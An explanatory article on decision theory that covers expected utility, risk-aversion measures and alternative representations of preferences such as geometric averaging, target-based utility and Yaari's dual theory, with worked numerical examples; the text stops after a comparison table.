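# Non-linear utility functions and their alternatives as representations of an agent's preferences

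## Utility functions over outcomes and what makes one non-linear

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome for an agent (anything that chooses, usually a person), with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Decision theorists mainly use these functions to represent choice under risk, where the agent knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes but not which one will happen. Under expected utility theory, the standard account, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products and chooses the option with the largest sum. Economists often draw the function as a curve over money that rises more and more slowly, and the same shape appears in arguments about lives saved or resources. People dispute whether such a curve is the natural way to represent an agent's preferences. The alternatives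 include using a different kind of average, weighting the probabilities, and using several utility functions at once.

### One gamble, three utility functions

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent considers exactly as good as the gamble. For an even chance of 0 or 100 units of something, such as money, that amount differs from agent to agent.

Consider a gamble with equal chances of yielding 0 and 100 units. If utility equals the number of units, the expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50, and the certainty equivalent, the sure amount with the same utility as the gamble, is 50 units. If utility is the square root of the number of units, the expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, and the certainty equivalent is only 25 units. If utility is the square of the number of units, the expected utility is 5,000 and the certainty equivalent is about 70.7 units.

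All three agents prefer more to less, so they would make the same choices between sure amounts and differ only in their attitudes to risk. If offered 60 units for the gamble, the first two would sell it and the third would keep it.

An agent who answers 25 may have a square-root utility function, or it may have a linear one and average 0 and 100 in a different way. The case for using expected utility rests mostly on a theorem.

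### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in their 1944 book on game theory. They started from preferences and derived the numbers. The things an agent ranks are lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and an outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as the agent cares. A lottery may have other lotteries as prizes. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), there are four axioms:

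- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C, with suitable probabilities, is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

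Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is death. Many people would say that $10 isn't worth any chance of dying, however small. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though doing so carries a small chance of death.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Decision Making under Risk* illustrate the independence axiom with a coin toss. An agent chooses between lotteries p and q, knowing that a coin will then be tossed. It gets its chosen lottery if the coin lands heads and a third lottery, r, if it lands tails. An agent that prefers p to q should still choose p, because it gets r on tails either way. This axiom gives expected utility theory most of its content, and many rival theories drop it.

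The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function on outcomes, called an expected-utility function, whose probability-weighted average ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. Nobody disputes the mathematics. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) formalised a proof, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) did so again in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each step.

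The proof also provides a way to measure utility. With a finite number of outcomes, there is a best one and a worst one. The utility of any lottery p is the probability t at which the agent is indifferent between p and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability t and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a t exists, and independence implies that it is unique, because a higher chance of the best outcome is always better.

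If p is mixed half and half with another lottery q, independence implies that the agent is indifferent to replacing each lottery with its matching best-or-worst gamble. The result is a single best-or-worst gamble whose chance of the best outcome is the average of the two values of t. So the utility of the mixture is the average of the two utilities, as expected utility requires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses holiday destinations to show how to measure utility. In its example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility ¾.

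### Why only the zero and the unit are free

Her choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If she had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have been 4, which is still three quarters of the way between them. The new numbers are four times the old ones plus one, and they lead to the same choices among all lotteries. In general, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the preferences it represents. In *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, Lynn compares this to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

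Any other change to the numbers alters the preferences, even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example with a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10, so taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

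The same is true of the three agents facing the 0-or-100 gamble. Taking the square root of an agent's utility function doesn't change its choices between certain outcomes, but it can change its choices between gambles.

### Linear in what?

Expected utility is always linear in the probabilities. Let p be the chance of winning 100 units, with 0 units otherwise. The expected utility of this gamble is 10p for the square-root agent and 10,000p for the squaring agent, so for each of them, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 51% adds as much expected utility as raising it from 98% to 99%. With three possible outcomes, one can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle, and MIT OpenCourseWare's notes derive from the independence axiom that the lines joining equally good lotteries must be straight and parallel. An agent with a curved utility function for money therefore still follows expected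 utility theory.

A utility function is linear or non-linear only relative to some quantity, meaning a measurable feature of outcomes such as wealth, lives saved or number of offspring. The term describes the shape of the plot of utility against that quantity, so someone has to choose the quantity first. Outcomes themselves have no scale. For the traveller above, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities 0, ¾ and 1, but these numbers alone form neither a straight line nor a curve, because there is no separate measure of where Bangkok falls between the other two. Plotting them against ticket price or average temperature would give a shape, but a different axis would give a different shape for the same traveller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of prizes in a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery include a banana, a new car and death, which also have no common scale.

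Numerical outcomes can usually be measured in more than one way, and whether a utility function is linear depends on the measure. Suppose a farmer values land strictly by its area and has an even chance of getting no land or a square field 100 metres on a side. The average area is 5,000 square metres, so she values the gamble as much as a guaranteed square field of that size, which has sides of about 70.7 metres. Her utility is linear in area. As a function of side length, it is the squaring function from the first example, and she appears risk-seeking because 70.7 metres is more than the gamble's average side length of 50 metres. Her preferences are the same under both measures.

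The choice of quantity matters a great deal with money too. The square-root agent valued the gamble at 25 units because the curve applied to winnings, starting from zero. If the agent already owns 1,000 units and the same curve applies to total wealth, the certainty equivalent rises to about 49.4, just below the gamble's average payoff. A report that somebody "has square-root utility" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the quantity the curve applies to.

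For any agent that satisfies the axioms, utility is also trivially linear in itself. So the useful questions are whether it is linear in some other quantity, such as wealth, lives or offspring, and why we should look at that quantity.

"Nonlinear utility" can also refer to a family of theories that drop linearity in the probabilities, as in Fishburn's (1988) chapter "Transitive Nonlinear Utility Theory". Below, "curved" and "non-linear" mean only that utility is not a straight line when plotted against a stated quantity.

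### Concave, convex, and how much

A utility function is concave in a quantity if each further unit adds less utility than the one before, and convex if each further unit adds more. For example, the square root function is concave and the square function is convex.

A straight line joining two points on a concave utility curve lies below the curve. The midpoint of the line gives the expected utility of an even gamble between the two amounts, and the point on the curve directly above it gives the utility of getting their average for sure. The agent therefore prefers the sure average, which is what economists mean by risk aversion. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* explains that an expected-utility agent is averse to every risk in a quantity exactly when its utility is concave in that quantity, neutral when it is linear, and risk-seeking when it is convex. The certainty equivalent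 is CE = u⁻¹(expected utility), and the risk premium is the average minus the certainty equivalent. For the 0-or-100 gamble, the premium is 25 under the square root and about −20.7 under the square.

To measure how curved a function is, one might try its second derivative u″, the rate at which the slope changes. But doubling all utilities doubles u″ and leaves the preferences as they were. Dividing by the slope u′ removes the problem and gives the Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

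absolute risk aversion at x = −u″(x) / u′(x)

*Risk Aversion* (Toda, 2017) derives the formula by finding the sure loss *a* that is as bad as a small gamble averaging zero, for an agent with wealth w. Losing *a* lowers utility by about *a* × u′(w). In the gamble, the effects of the slope cancel across gains and losses, leaving only the effect of the curvature, which lowers expected utility by about −½ × u″(w) × the variance of the gamble. Setting the two reductions equal makes *a* about half the variance times −u″/u′. For example, suppose the square-root agent has 100 units and faces an even chance of winning or losing 10. The variance is 100 and the absolute risk aversion is 0.005, so the agent should pay about 0.25 to avoid the gamble. The exact figure is 0.2506.

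In *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, Pratt (1964) studied utility functions for money and also considered risks as a proportion of a person's total wealth, x. The natural measure for these proportional risks is relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by x. It has no unit, so its value is the same whether wealth is measured in dollars or yen.

Economists mostly use a few families of utility function. In the last column of the table, we assume the agent has nothing besides the prize.

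| Family | Utility of x | Absolute risk aversion | Relative risk aversion | Certainty equivalent of 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Power (square root) | √x | 1/(2x) | ½ | 25 |
| Power (square) | x² | −1/x | −1 | 70.7 |
| Logarithmic | log x | 1/x | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential, α = 0.01 | −e^(−0.01x) | 0.01 | 0.01x | 38.0 |

The general power function is x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ is the relative risk aversion. The formula is undefined at ρ = 1, where the logarithm replaces it. The logarithmic row shows zero because log x falls without limit as x approaches 0, so an agent with nothing else would prefer any positive sum to the gamble. The same agent values the gamble at 41.4 if it starts with 100 units and at 48.8 if it starts with 1,000. An agent with exponential utility values the gamble at 38.0 however much it owns, because its absolute risk aversion is constant. Many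 economists find this implausible for humans, since rich people seem more willing than poor people to take a risk of a fixed size.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm as a utility function for wealth in 1738, in a Latin paper later translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, which yields a logarithm. He applied this function to insurance and to gambles such as the St Petersburg game, whose average payout is infinite.

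The Arrow–Pratt measure also allows comparisons between agents. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes prove that three conditions are equivalent: one agent's absolute risk aversion is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, its certainty equivalent is at least as low for every gamble, and its utility function is a concave transformation of the other's. If each agent is more risk-averse than the other at some levels of wealth, neither is more risk-averse overall, and which one is more cautious can depend on the stakes.

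### Description, rationality and survival

Arguments about curved utility functions often run together three questions: which formula describes an agent, which preferences are rational, and which agents survive.

A utility formula can be tested by whether it predicts an agent's choices. An agent whose utility is the square root of winnings values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 25, and should value an even chance of 0 or 400 at 100. If a real person gives the first answer but refuses to trade the second gamble for 120, the square-root formula is wrong for that person, and perhaps expected utility is too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility reports an objection from several philosophers that even an agent whose preferences fit a utility function perfectly may not actually have one, since other formulas may represent the same preferences equally well.

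The four axioms do not restrict the shape of the utility curve. They allow certainty equivalents of 25, 50 and 70.7, and only a pattern across several choices can violate an axiom. The theorem implies how people ought to choose only if rational preferences must satisfy the axioms. That premise is controversial, but evidence that people violate the axioms does not refute it, because those people may be making mistakes.

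An agent can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and still be almost certain to lose everything. For example, suppose an agent's utility is the square of its wealth, and it can repeatedly stake all its wealth on a fair coin. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.5, and tails leaves it with nothing. Each toss raises its expected utility by 12.5%, since half of 1.5² is 1.125, so the agent plays every time and would also commit to ten tosses in advance. The chance that it still has any money after ten tosses is 1 in 1,024.

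## Different formulas for the same preferences, and what curvature measures

An agent might value an even chance of 0 or 100 units the same as a certain 25, either because its utility function is curved or because it averages outcomes in an unusual way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't be used to tell which, because it starts from the agent's choices and yields a function that fits them.

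### How choices fix the curve

We can plot a whole utility curve using the same best-or-worst gambles that gave Bangkok its utility of ¾. Suppose the worst outcome is 0 units and the best is 100, and an agent is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome. For 49 units the matching chance is 70%, and for 64 units it is 80%. Plotting these probabilities against the amounts gives the square-root curve, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If another agent's probabilities were 25%, 49% and 64%, the plot would be a straight line.

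This procedure doesn't require each additional unit to be worth less to the agent than the last. The curve summarises the agent's choices between gambles, and many different motives could produce those choices. More than one formula can also represent them.

### Other averages, same preferences

A pseudonymous writer on the web forum LessWrong, StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, works this out for a whole family of averages. Let V be a function that gives each outcome a number, and let f be any continuous, strictly increasing function. To get the f-expectation of V, apply f to each possible value, take the ordinary probability-weighted average, and then undo f:

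f-expectation of V = f⁻¹(E[f(V)])

If f(V) = V, this is the ordinary expectation. If f(V) = log V, it is the geometric expectation, the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. If f(V) = −1/V, it is the harmonic expectation. The minus sign is there only to make f increasing.

To prove the equivalence, suppose an agent picks the lottery with the highest f⁻¹(E[f(V)]). Since f is strictly increasing, f⁻¹ is too, so applying it never changes which of two numbers is larger. The agent is therefore also picking the lottery with the highest E[f(V)], which is the ordinary expectation of U = f(V). Conversely, given an expected-utility function U, let V = f⁻¹(U). The f-expectation of V is then f⁻¹(E[U]), which ranks lotteries as E[U] does.

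This works only if the utilities lie in the range of f. The logarithm takes every real value, so every expected-utility function has a geometric counterpart. For positive V, −1/V is always negative, so a harmonic counterpart exists only if all the utilities can be shifted below zero, which is impossible when utility has no upper limit.

The table applies four of these averages to an even chance of 10 or 40 units.

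| Average of the amounts | Utility function with the same preferences | Sure amount as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Power mean (squares) | x² | 29.2 |
| Arithmetic | x | 25 |
| Geometric | ln x | 20 |
| Harmonic | −1/x | 16 |

The last column lists certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent, u⁻¹(expected utility), is itself an f-expectation, with the number of units as V and the utility function as f. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) note in *Outside options and risk attitude* that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya worked out in 1934 when one such average is always at least as high as another, though they didn't apply the result to choice under risk. This was ten years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

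The four rows describe different kinds of agent only if V is the number of units in all of them. If V can differ between rows, they can all describe the same preferences. For example, for a prize of x units, with x below 148, let V = 1/(5 − ln x). Then 10 units have a value of 0.371 and 40 units a value of 0.763. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.499, which is the value of 20 units. An agent that takes the harmonic mean of these values makes exactly the same choices as the agent in the geometric row.

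So the claim that an agent "averages geometrically" has no content until we define V by something other than the agent's choices between gambles, such as a count of coins or lives. If V is a sum of money, the claim is a prediction that could be wrong. An agent that maximises the geometric expectation of its money must value an even chance of 10 or 40 at 20, an even chance of 100 or 400 at 200, and an even chance of 1 or 100 at 10.

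StrivingForLegibility also treats the equivalence as an impossibility result. No choice of f can capture preferences that break the axioms, such as a group's preference for tossing a coin over giving the prize directly to one member. Nesting different averages can capture such preferences, for example by taking the geometric average, across people, of each person's expected utility.

### The case for the geometric expectation

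Even if two formulas lead to the same choices, one may explain those choices better. Scott Garrabrant, whose *Geometric Rationality* posts were the starting point for StrivingForLegibility, argues that many quantities combine more naturally by multiplication than by addition. On this view, having to take a logarithm before averaging suggests that the numbers should have been multiplied instead. The geometric expectation also keeps its unit. For an even chance of $10 or $40, it is $20, or 2,000 cents if the amounts are counted in cents. The expected logarithm is about 3.0 in dollars and 7.6 in cents, and it is hard to say what unit either number has.

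Garrabrant also interprets the product as the result of a bargain between a gambler's possible future selves. In the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Here the parties are the future selves, and each self's probability is its bargaining weight. A bet that leaves one of them with nothing makes the product zero, so no self can be sacrificed entirely for the others. This bargain produces the same bets as the Kelly rule, which sizes stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

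These points could persuade somebody to prefer one notation, but an agent would make the same choices under either, because both formulas rank all lotteries over positive amounts of wealth the same way.

In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Harwood makes the stronger claim that the choice of average is separate from the choice of utility function. Suppose two people agree completely on how good every outcome is, but one maximises the arithmetic average of goodness and the other the geometric average. They act differently only when outcomes are uncertain. Harwood thinks it is a mistake to say that the second person has a different utility function, because the two agree on all the utilities. If she held that goodness is the logarithm of wealth, a defender of expected utility would have to describe her as maximising the expectation of ln(ln(wealth)), which seems an odd account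 of what she is doing.

The logarithm also adds an ethical assumption. If utility is logarithmic in the number of people alive, saving a life is worth less in a world of 10 billion people than in a world of 9 billion. Someone could reject that and still want to be careful with gambles. Harwood considers a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling all the goodness in the universe and a 49% chance of destroying it. Anyone who maximises the arithmetic average must accept it every time it is offered, until everything is gone, while anyone who maximises the geometric average must refuse. Harwood also gives an argument from long-run growth, which economists usually make about wealth.

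All of this requires a measure of goodness defined independently of gambles. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, utility is the function whose ordinary expectation ranks the agent's lotteries, so "the geometric average of utility" makes no sense. Harwood instead uses "utility" to mean the amount of good in an outcome, as some ethical theory might measure it. A theory that only ranks outcomes, without measuring how much better one is than another, isn't enough to support either average.

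### Zeros, negative values and bystanders

The equivalence fails at zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. StrivingForLegibility suggests setting it to minus infinity and expects the results to still hold. But the continuity axiom fails, as one of Harwood's examples shows. A population can either shrink to 0.1% of its size for certain, or face a 1 in 10^100,000 chance of extinction and otherwise grow arbitrarily large. The geometric average of the gamble is zero, so a geometric averager chooses the certain collapse. The same is true for any nonzero chance of extinction, whereas continuity requires the gamble to become at least as good as the collapse once that chance is small enough. Geometric averaging is therefore a different theory from expected utility when zeros are possible.

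The rule is also crude, because every gamble with any chance of extinction averages to zero, whether the chance is 1% or 99%. Harwood repairs this by replacing zero with a tiny positive number and letting it shrink. The repaired rule ranks gambles by their probability of extinction, lowest first, and uses the other outcomes only to break ties. It ranks the 1% risk above the 99% risk, but it still violates continuity.

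Negative values cause more trouble. The product of −10 and −40 is 400, so an even chance of these two bad outcomes would have a geometric average of 20. For −10 and 40, the square root isn't a real number. Adding a constant could make every value positive, but the choice of constant affects the agent's decisions. Adding 100 to both prizes, then subtracting it from their geometric average, makes an even chance of 10 or 40 worth 24.1 units instead of 20. A geometric average needs a fixed zero, which an expected-utility function doesn't have, as the traveller's three cities showed. Wealth and lives have a natural zero, but it is much less clear that welfare or strength of desire has one, or that neither can fall below it.

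Because the geometric average depends on where zero is set, it can rank options differently when people unaffected by the decision are counted. In another of Harwood's cases, a thousand people are about to die. One option saves one of them, picked at random. The other has a 1% chance of saving them all. Each of the thousand would vote for the gamble, which raises their chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%. If the decision-maker counts only the thousand, the geometric average is 1 for the safe option and 0 for the gamble. If she also counts a million other people who are in no danger, it is 1,000,001 for the safe option and about 1,000,010 for the gamble.

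The same thing can happen without any zeros. A starship captain can save 540,000 of his million passengers for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of saving them all and a 90% chance of saving 500,000. Another fleet of a million, light years away and out of contact, may or may not have survived. If it has perished, the safe option has the higher geometric average of total survivors (540,000 against about 536,000). If it is intact, the gamble does (about 1,544,000 against 1,540,000). It seems absurd that the captain's choice should depend on whether the other fleet survived. Harwood concedes that this looks strange, but replies that a conservationist would reasonably take fewer risks with a colony of parrots if she believed it was the last one. Switching to expected utility would not solve the problem, since a captain who maximises the expected logarithm of total survivors makes the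 same choices. Among expected-utility agents, only those with linear or exponential utility can always ignore the other fleet.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Another translation replaces utilities with probabilities. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, begin with a bounded utility function and rescale it so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 in this way has the same form as a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that some random quantity is no larger than x. So one can imagine a random target T, independent of the gamble, with U(x) equal to the probability that T is at most x. Averaging U over the possible results of a gamble X gives the probability that the gamble meets the target:

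E[U(X)] = P(X ≥ T)

For example, U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/50) corresponds to an exponentially distributed target with a mean of 50. A prize of 10 units meets the target with probability 18.1%, and a prize of 40 with probability 55.1%, so an even chance of 10 or 40 meets it with probability 36.6%. A sure 22.8 units meets it with the same probability, so 22.8 units is the gamble's certainty equivalent.

The slope of the utility function at x is the probability density of the target there. This utility function is concave because low targets are more likely than high ones, so the first few units add the most to the agent's chance of meeting the target. The target also explains why exponential utility has constant absolute risk aversion, here 0.02. If an exponential target lies above what the agent already has, the remaining distance to it is again exponential with a mean of 50, however much the agent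 has. The agent therefore evaluates a gamble of a given size the same way at every level of wealth.

Other targets give utility functions of other shapes. If the agent needs at least 30 units, an even chance of 10 or 40 succeeds half the time and a sure 25 never does, so the agent gambles. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, show that a bell-shaped target centred on what the person has now gives an S-shaped utility function, convex for losses and concave for gains. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people actually choose, uses a similar function. Bordley and LiCalzi also extend the equivalence to Leonard Savage's version of expected utility, in which the agent supplies its own probabilities. If somebody's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, an observer cannot tell from those choices whether the person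 is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

It is less clear what the target might be. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three readings: what the agent would get by declining all the gambles, a survival threshold that it knows only roughly, and the prize that somebody in its position could fairly expect. They admit that none is completely convincing, but find them more illuminating than the usual accounts of cardinal utility.

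Some decisions have a real target. A company bidding for a contract may not know the customer's requirements, but it can estimate them, and those estimates would determine its utility function independently of its past gambles. Bordley and LiCalzi think people may also find it easier to draw a probability curve for a target than to answer questions about utilities. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, which applies the method to decisions with several objectives, describes it as "more natural for some classes of decisions".

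The translation requires a bounded utility function, and linear and logarithmic utility are unbounded if wealth has no ceiling. It also requires a target that is independent of the gamble. Suppose two share portfolios each return 8%, one in a year of high inflation and the other in a year of low inflation. If the investor's target rises with inflation, the 8% return is more likely to meet it in the low-inflation year, and no utility function over the stated return can capture the difference. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions over several attributes have no target form.

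### Diminishing value or caution about risk

Suppose a woman is indifferent between 20 units and an even chance of 10 or 40, and her other choices also fit a logarithmic utility function. The same expected-utility function would represent her preferences whether going from 10 to 20 units would improve her life as much as going from 20 to 40, or every unit matters equally to her and she dislikes leaving things to chance.

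Daniel Ellsberg drew this distinction in a 1954 article, "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'". Earlier economists had used "utility" for the satisfaction a person gets from goods, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same word for an index based on choices between gambles. Their theorem does not guarantee that the two match.

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, object that the usual measures of risk attitude mix a person's attitude to risk with how strongly the person prefers one sure outcome to another. To separate the two, they compare the expected-utility function u with a value function v that measures the strength of those preferences. By "relative" risk aversion they mean caution relative to v, whereas Pratt's relative risk aversion concerns risks as a proportion of wealth.

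Suppose the woman's value function turns out to be the square root. The amount halfway in value between 10 and 40 is then 22.5 units. Someone with her values and no particular feelings about risk would sell the gamble for 22.5, against an average payoff of 25. She sells it for 20. So half of her risk premium of 5 comes from diminishing value and the other half from caution. In general, if u = h(v), so that h turns value into utility, absolute risk aversion divides into two parts:

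−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ × (−h″/h′)

With u = ln x and v = √x, each part equals 1/(2x).

Using the formula requires measuring v without gambles, for instance by asking people which of two improvements they would welcome more. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* reports a field study that did this in two consecutive years with 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices. The farmers' risk attitudes were distinct from their strengths of preference, which is evidence against treating every curved utility function for money as a measure of how much people enjoy money. This evidence depends on the farmers' answers about strength of preference being meaningful, which could be doubted because those answers, unlike choices between gambles, didn't commit the farmers to anything.

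The philosopher John Broome doubted that there is always a separate v to find. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he tentatively accepted what he called "Bernoulli's hypothesis", the view that a person's good is exactly the quantity whose expectation it is best for her to maximise. He argued that we may have no precise idea of amounts of good apart from how we weigh them against each other, and that weighing them under uncertainty is one of the main ways we do so. If he is right, there may be no answer to whether the woman's units lose value or she is cautious about value. On his view, nothing independent of gambles fixes the V in the f-expectation, whereas Harwood's account and Dyer and Sarin's both require something that does.

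Raskin and Cochran, writing in the *Western Journal of Agricultural Economics*, point out that the coefficient of absolute risk aversion depends on the unit in which outcomes are measured. A coefficient of 0.0001 per dollar means that marginal utility falls by 0.01% with each extra dollar. With outcomes in thousands of dollars, the same preferences have a coefficient of 0.1 per thousand dollars.

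Relative risk aversion avoids that problem, but Meyer and Meyer (2005), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, stress that it still depends on which variable one treats as the outcome. If a person has logarithmic utility for total wealth, with 900 in a house and 100 in income, her relative risk aversion is 1 when measured over wealth and 0.1 when measured over income. Two studies could report those figures for the same person and appear to contradict each other.

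### Limited opportunities

People mostly want money for what they can do with it. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an online essay, defines the utility of a stock of resources as the value of the best outcome the agent could reach with it. Under this definition, an agent's utility function can be curved even if the agent has no feelings about risk.

Suppose an agent has four projects that cost 10 units each and are worth 8, 5, 3 and 2, and that it can also fund part of a project for a proportional share of its worth. It funds the best ones first, so it achieves a total worth of 8 with 10 units, 13 with 20, 16 with 30 and 18 with 40. An even chance of 10 or 40 units gives it an expected worth of 13, the same as a sure 20 units. The agent values the worth of its projects linearly, but it treats units as the logarithmic agent does in this gamble because each additional 10 units funds a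 less valuable project.

If more projects worth 5 kept turning up after the first, the agent would achieve 8 with 10 units and 23 with 40, and it would not sell the gamble for less than 25. Its values would be the same as before. The essay presents the exhaustion of good projects as a very general reason to expect concave utility for resources. The argument is convincing for agents that can run out of good projects, but it has less force for anyone whose contribution is small compared with the opportunities available.

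Goods that can't be bought in parts have the opposite effect. Suppose a machine costs 40 units and is worth 10 to an agent, while anything else it could buy is worth 1 for every 10 units spent. A sure 25 units is worth 2.5 to this agent, but an even chance of 10 or 40 is worth 5.5, because half the time the agent gets the machine. It would also choose the gamble over a sure 39 units, which are worth only 3.9. Its utility is convex just below the price of the machine and could well be concave again above it. Credit would remove most of the effect, since an agent that could borrow one unit would take the 39.

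For some purposes, it doesn't matter why a utility function is curved. The essay describes two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who have equal chances of both receiving 10 gold pieces or both receiving 40. Amicus's utility is concave (say, the square root of his gold) and Vespasian's is convex (say, the square of his). They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus some gold if they turn out poor, and that Amicus will give Vespasian the same amount if they turn out rich. If the amount is 5, Amicus's expected utility rises from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025. Both gain whether Vespasian's utility is convex because he enjoys risk or because he is saving up for a house.

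### Fallbacks

Most people who take a gamble have something to fall back on if it goes badly. A firm can declare bankruptcy, and a worker can leave a bad job and train for another. Curello and colleagues study how such outside options affect the risks an agent seems willing to take. They note that Adam Smith made the connection in 1776, when he remarked that limited liability encourages people who would never risk everything in a private partnership to invest in joint-stock companies.

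The agent in their model sees the result of its gamble and then keeps whichever is better, the prize or the fallback. If it has a fallback worth 20 units, an even chance of 10 or 40 effectively becomes an even chance of 20 or 40. An agent with logarithmic utility would have sold the original gamble for 20, but with the fallback it asks for 28.3. That is more than the gamble's average payoff, so an observer who didn't know about the fallback would conclude that the agent likes risk.

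When the fallback is uncertain and independent of the gamble, write G(x) for the probability that it is worth at most x. An extra unit of prize helps only if the agent keeps the prize, so the slope of its apparent utility function u is the true slope v′(x) multiplied by G(x). It follows that

u″/u′ = v″/v′ + G′/G

The last term is never negative, because G cannot fall as x rises. A fallback therefore makes the agent's choices less risk-averse, whatever its true attitude to risk. Adding unrelated risks to the agent's wealth, by contrast, can make it more or less cautious. Curello and colleagues prove that adding an outside option is the only kind of change to a decision problem that always reduces risk aversion.

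Castagnoli and Li Calzi also suggested that their target could be the value of walking away, but their agent cares only about whether the prize beats that value. The slope of its utility is the target's probability density, which can rise or fall. An agent that keeps the better of the prize and the fallback also cares how much better the prize is, so a fallback bends its utility curve in only one direction.

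The theorem's converse also holds under mild technical conditions. If one agent is less risk-averse than another, some fallback would make the second agent choose exactly as the first does. The ratio of the slope of the first agent's utility function to the slope of the second's rises with x, so it can serve as G once it is rescaled to reach 1 at the top of the range. From an agent's choices alone, one can therefore infer only that its true risk aversion is at least as high as it appears.

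An agent that values every gamble with outcomes between 0 and 100 units at its average may have linear utility. It may also have square-root utility and a fallback that it can take in place of the gamble's outcome, if the fallback is worth at most x units with probability √(x/100). In both cases, it would refuse to sell an even chance of 0 or 100 units for 49. Without the fallback, the square-root agent would sell that gamble for as little as 25.

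## Representations that allow preferences expected utility forbids

Replacing the ordinary average of utilities with a geometric or harmonic one produces the same choices as some expected-utility function, as long as the outcomes have no fixed numerical values. Weighting the probabilities, however, can produce choices that no expected-utility function matches. For example, an agent that values every unit equally might value an even chance of 0 or 100 units at 25 because it treats a 50% chance of winning as if it were 25%.

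### Yaari's dual theory

Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, worked out a theory of agents like this. List a gamble's prizes from smallest to largest as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of winning at least xᵢ. The agent values the gamble at

x₁ + f(P₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + … + f(Pₙ) × (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

In the dual theory, an agent values a gamble by first counting the smallest prize in full, because it is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each increase from one prize to the next, multiplied by f(p), where p is the chance of winning at least the larger prize. The function f runs from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1 and, according to EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, is continuous and never falls. If f(p) = p, the total is the gamble's average payoff. The total is always a sum of money, so it is also the gamble's certainty equivalent.

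Let f(p) = p². A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is then worth p²x. An expected-utility agent with square-root utility gives the same gamble an expected utility of p√x, which is the utility of receiving p²x for sure. The two agents therefore value every gamble of this kind equally, but they disagree about gambles whose smaller prize is above zero.

| Gamble | Linear utility, weight p² | Square-root utility, plain probabilities |
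|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 81 | 81 |
| Even chance of 50 or 100 | 62.5 | 72.9 |
| Even chance of 100 or 200 | 125 | 145.7 |

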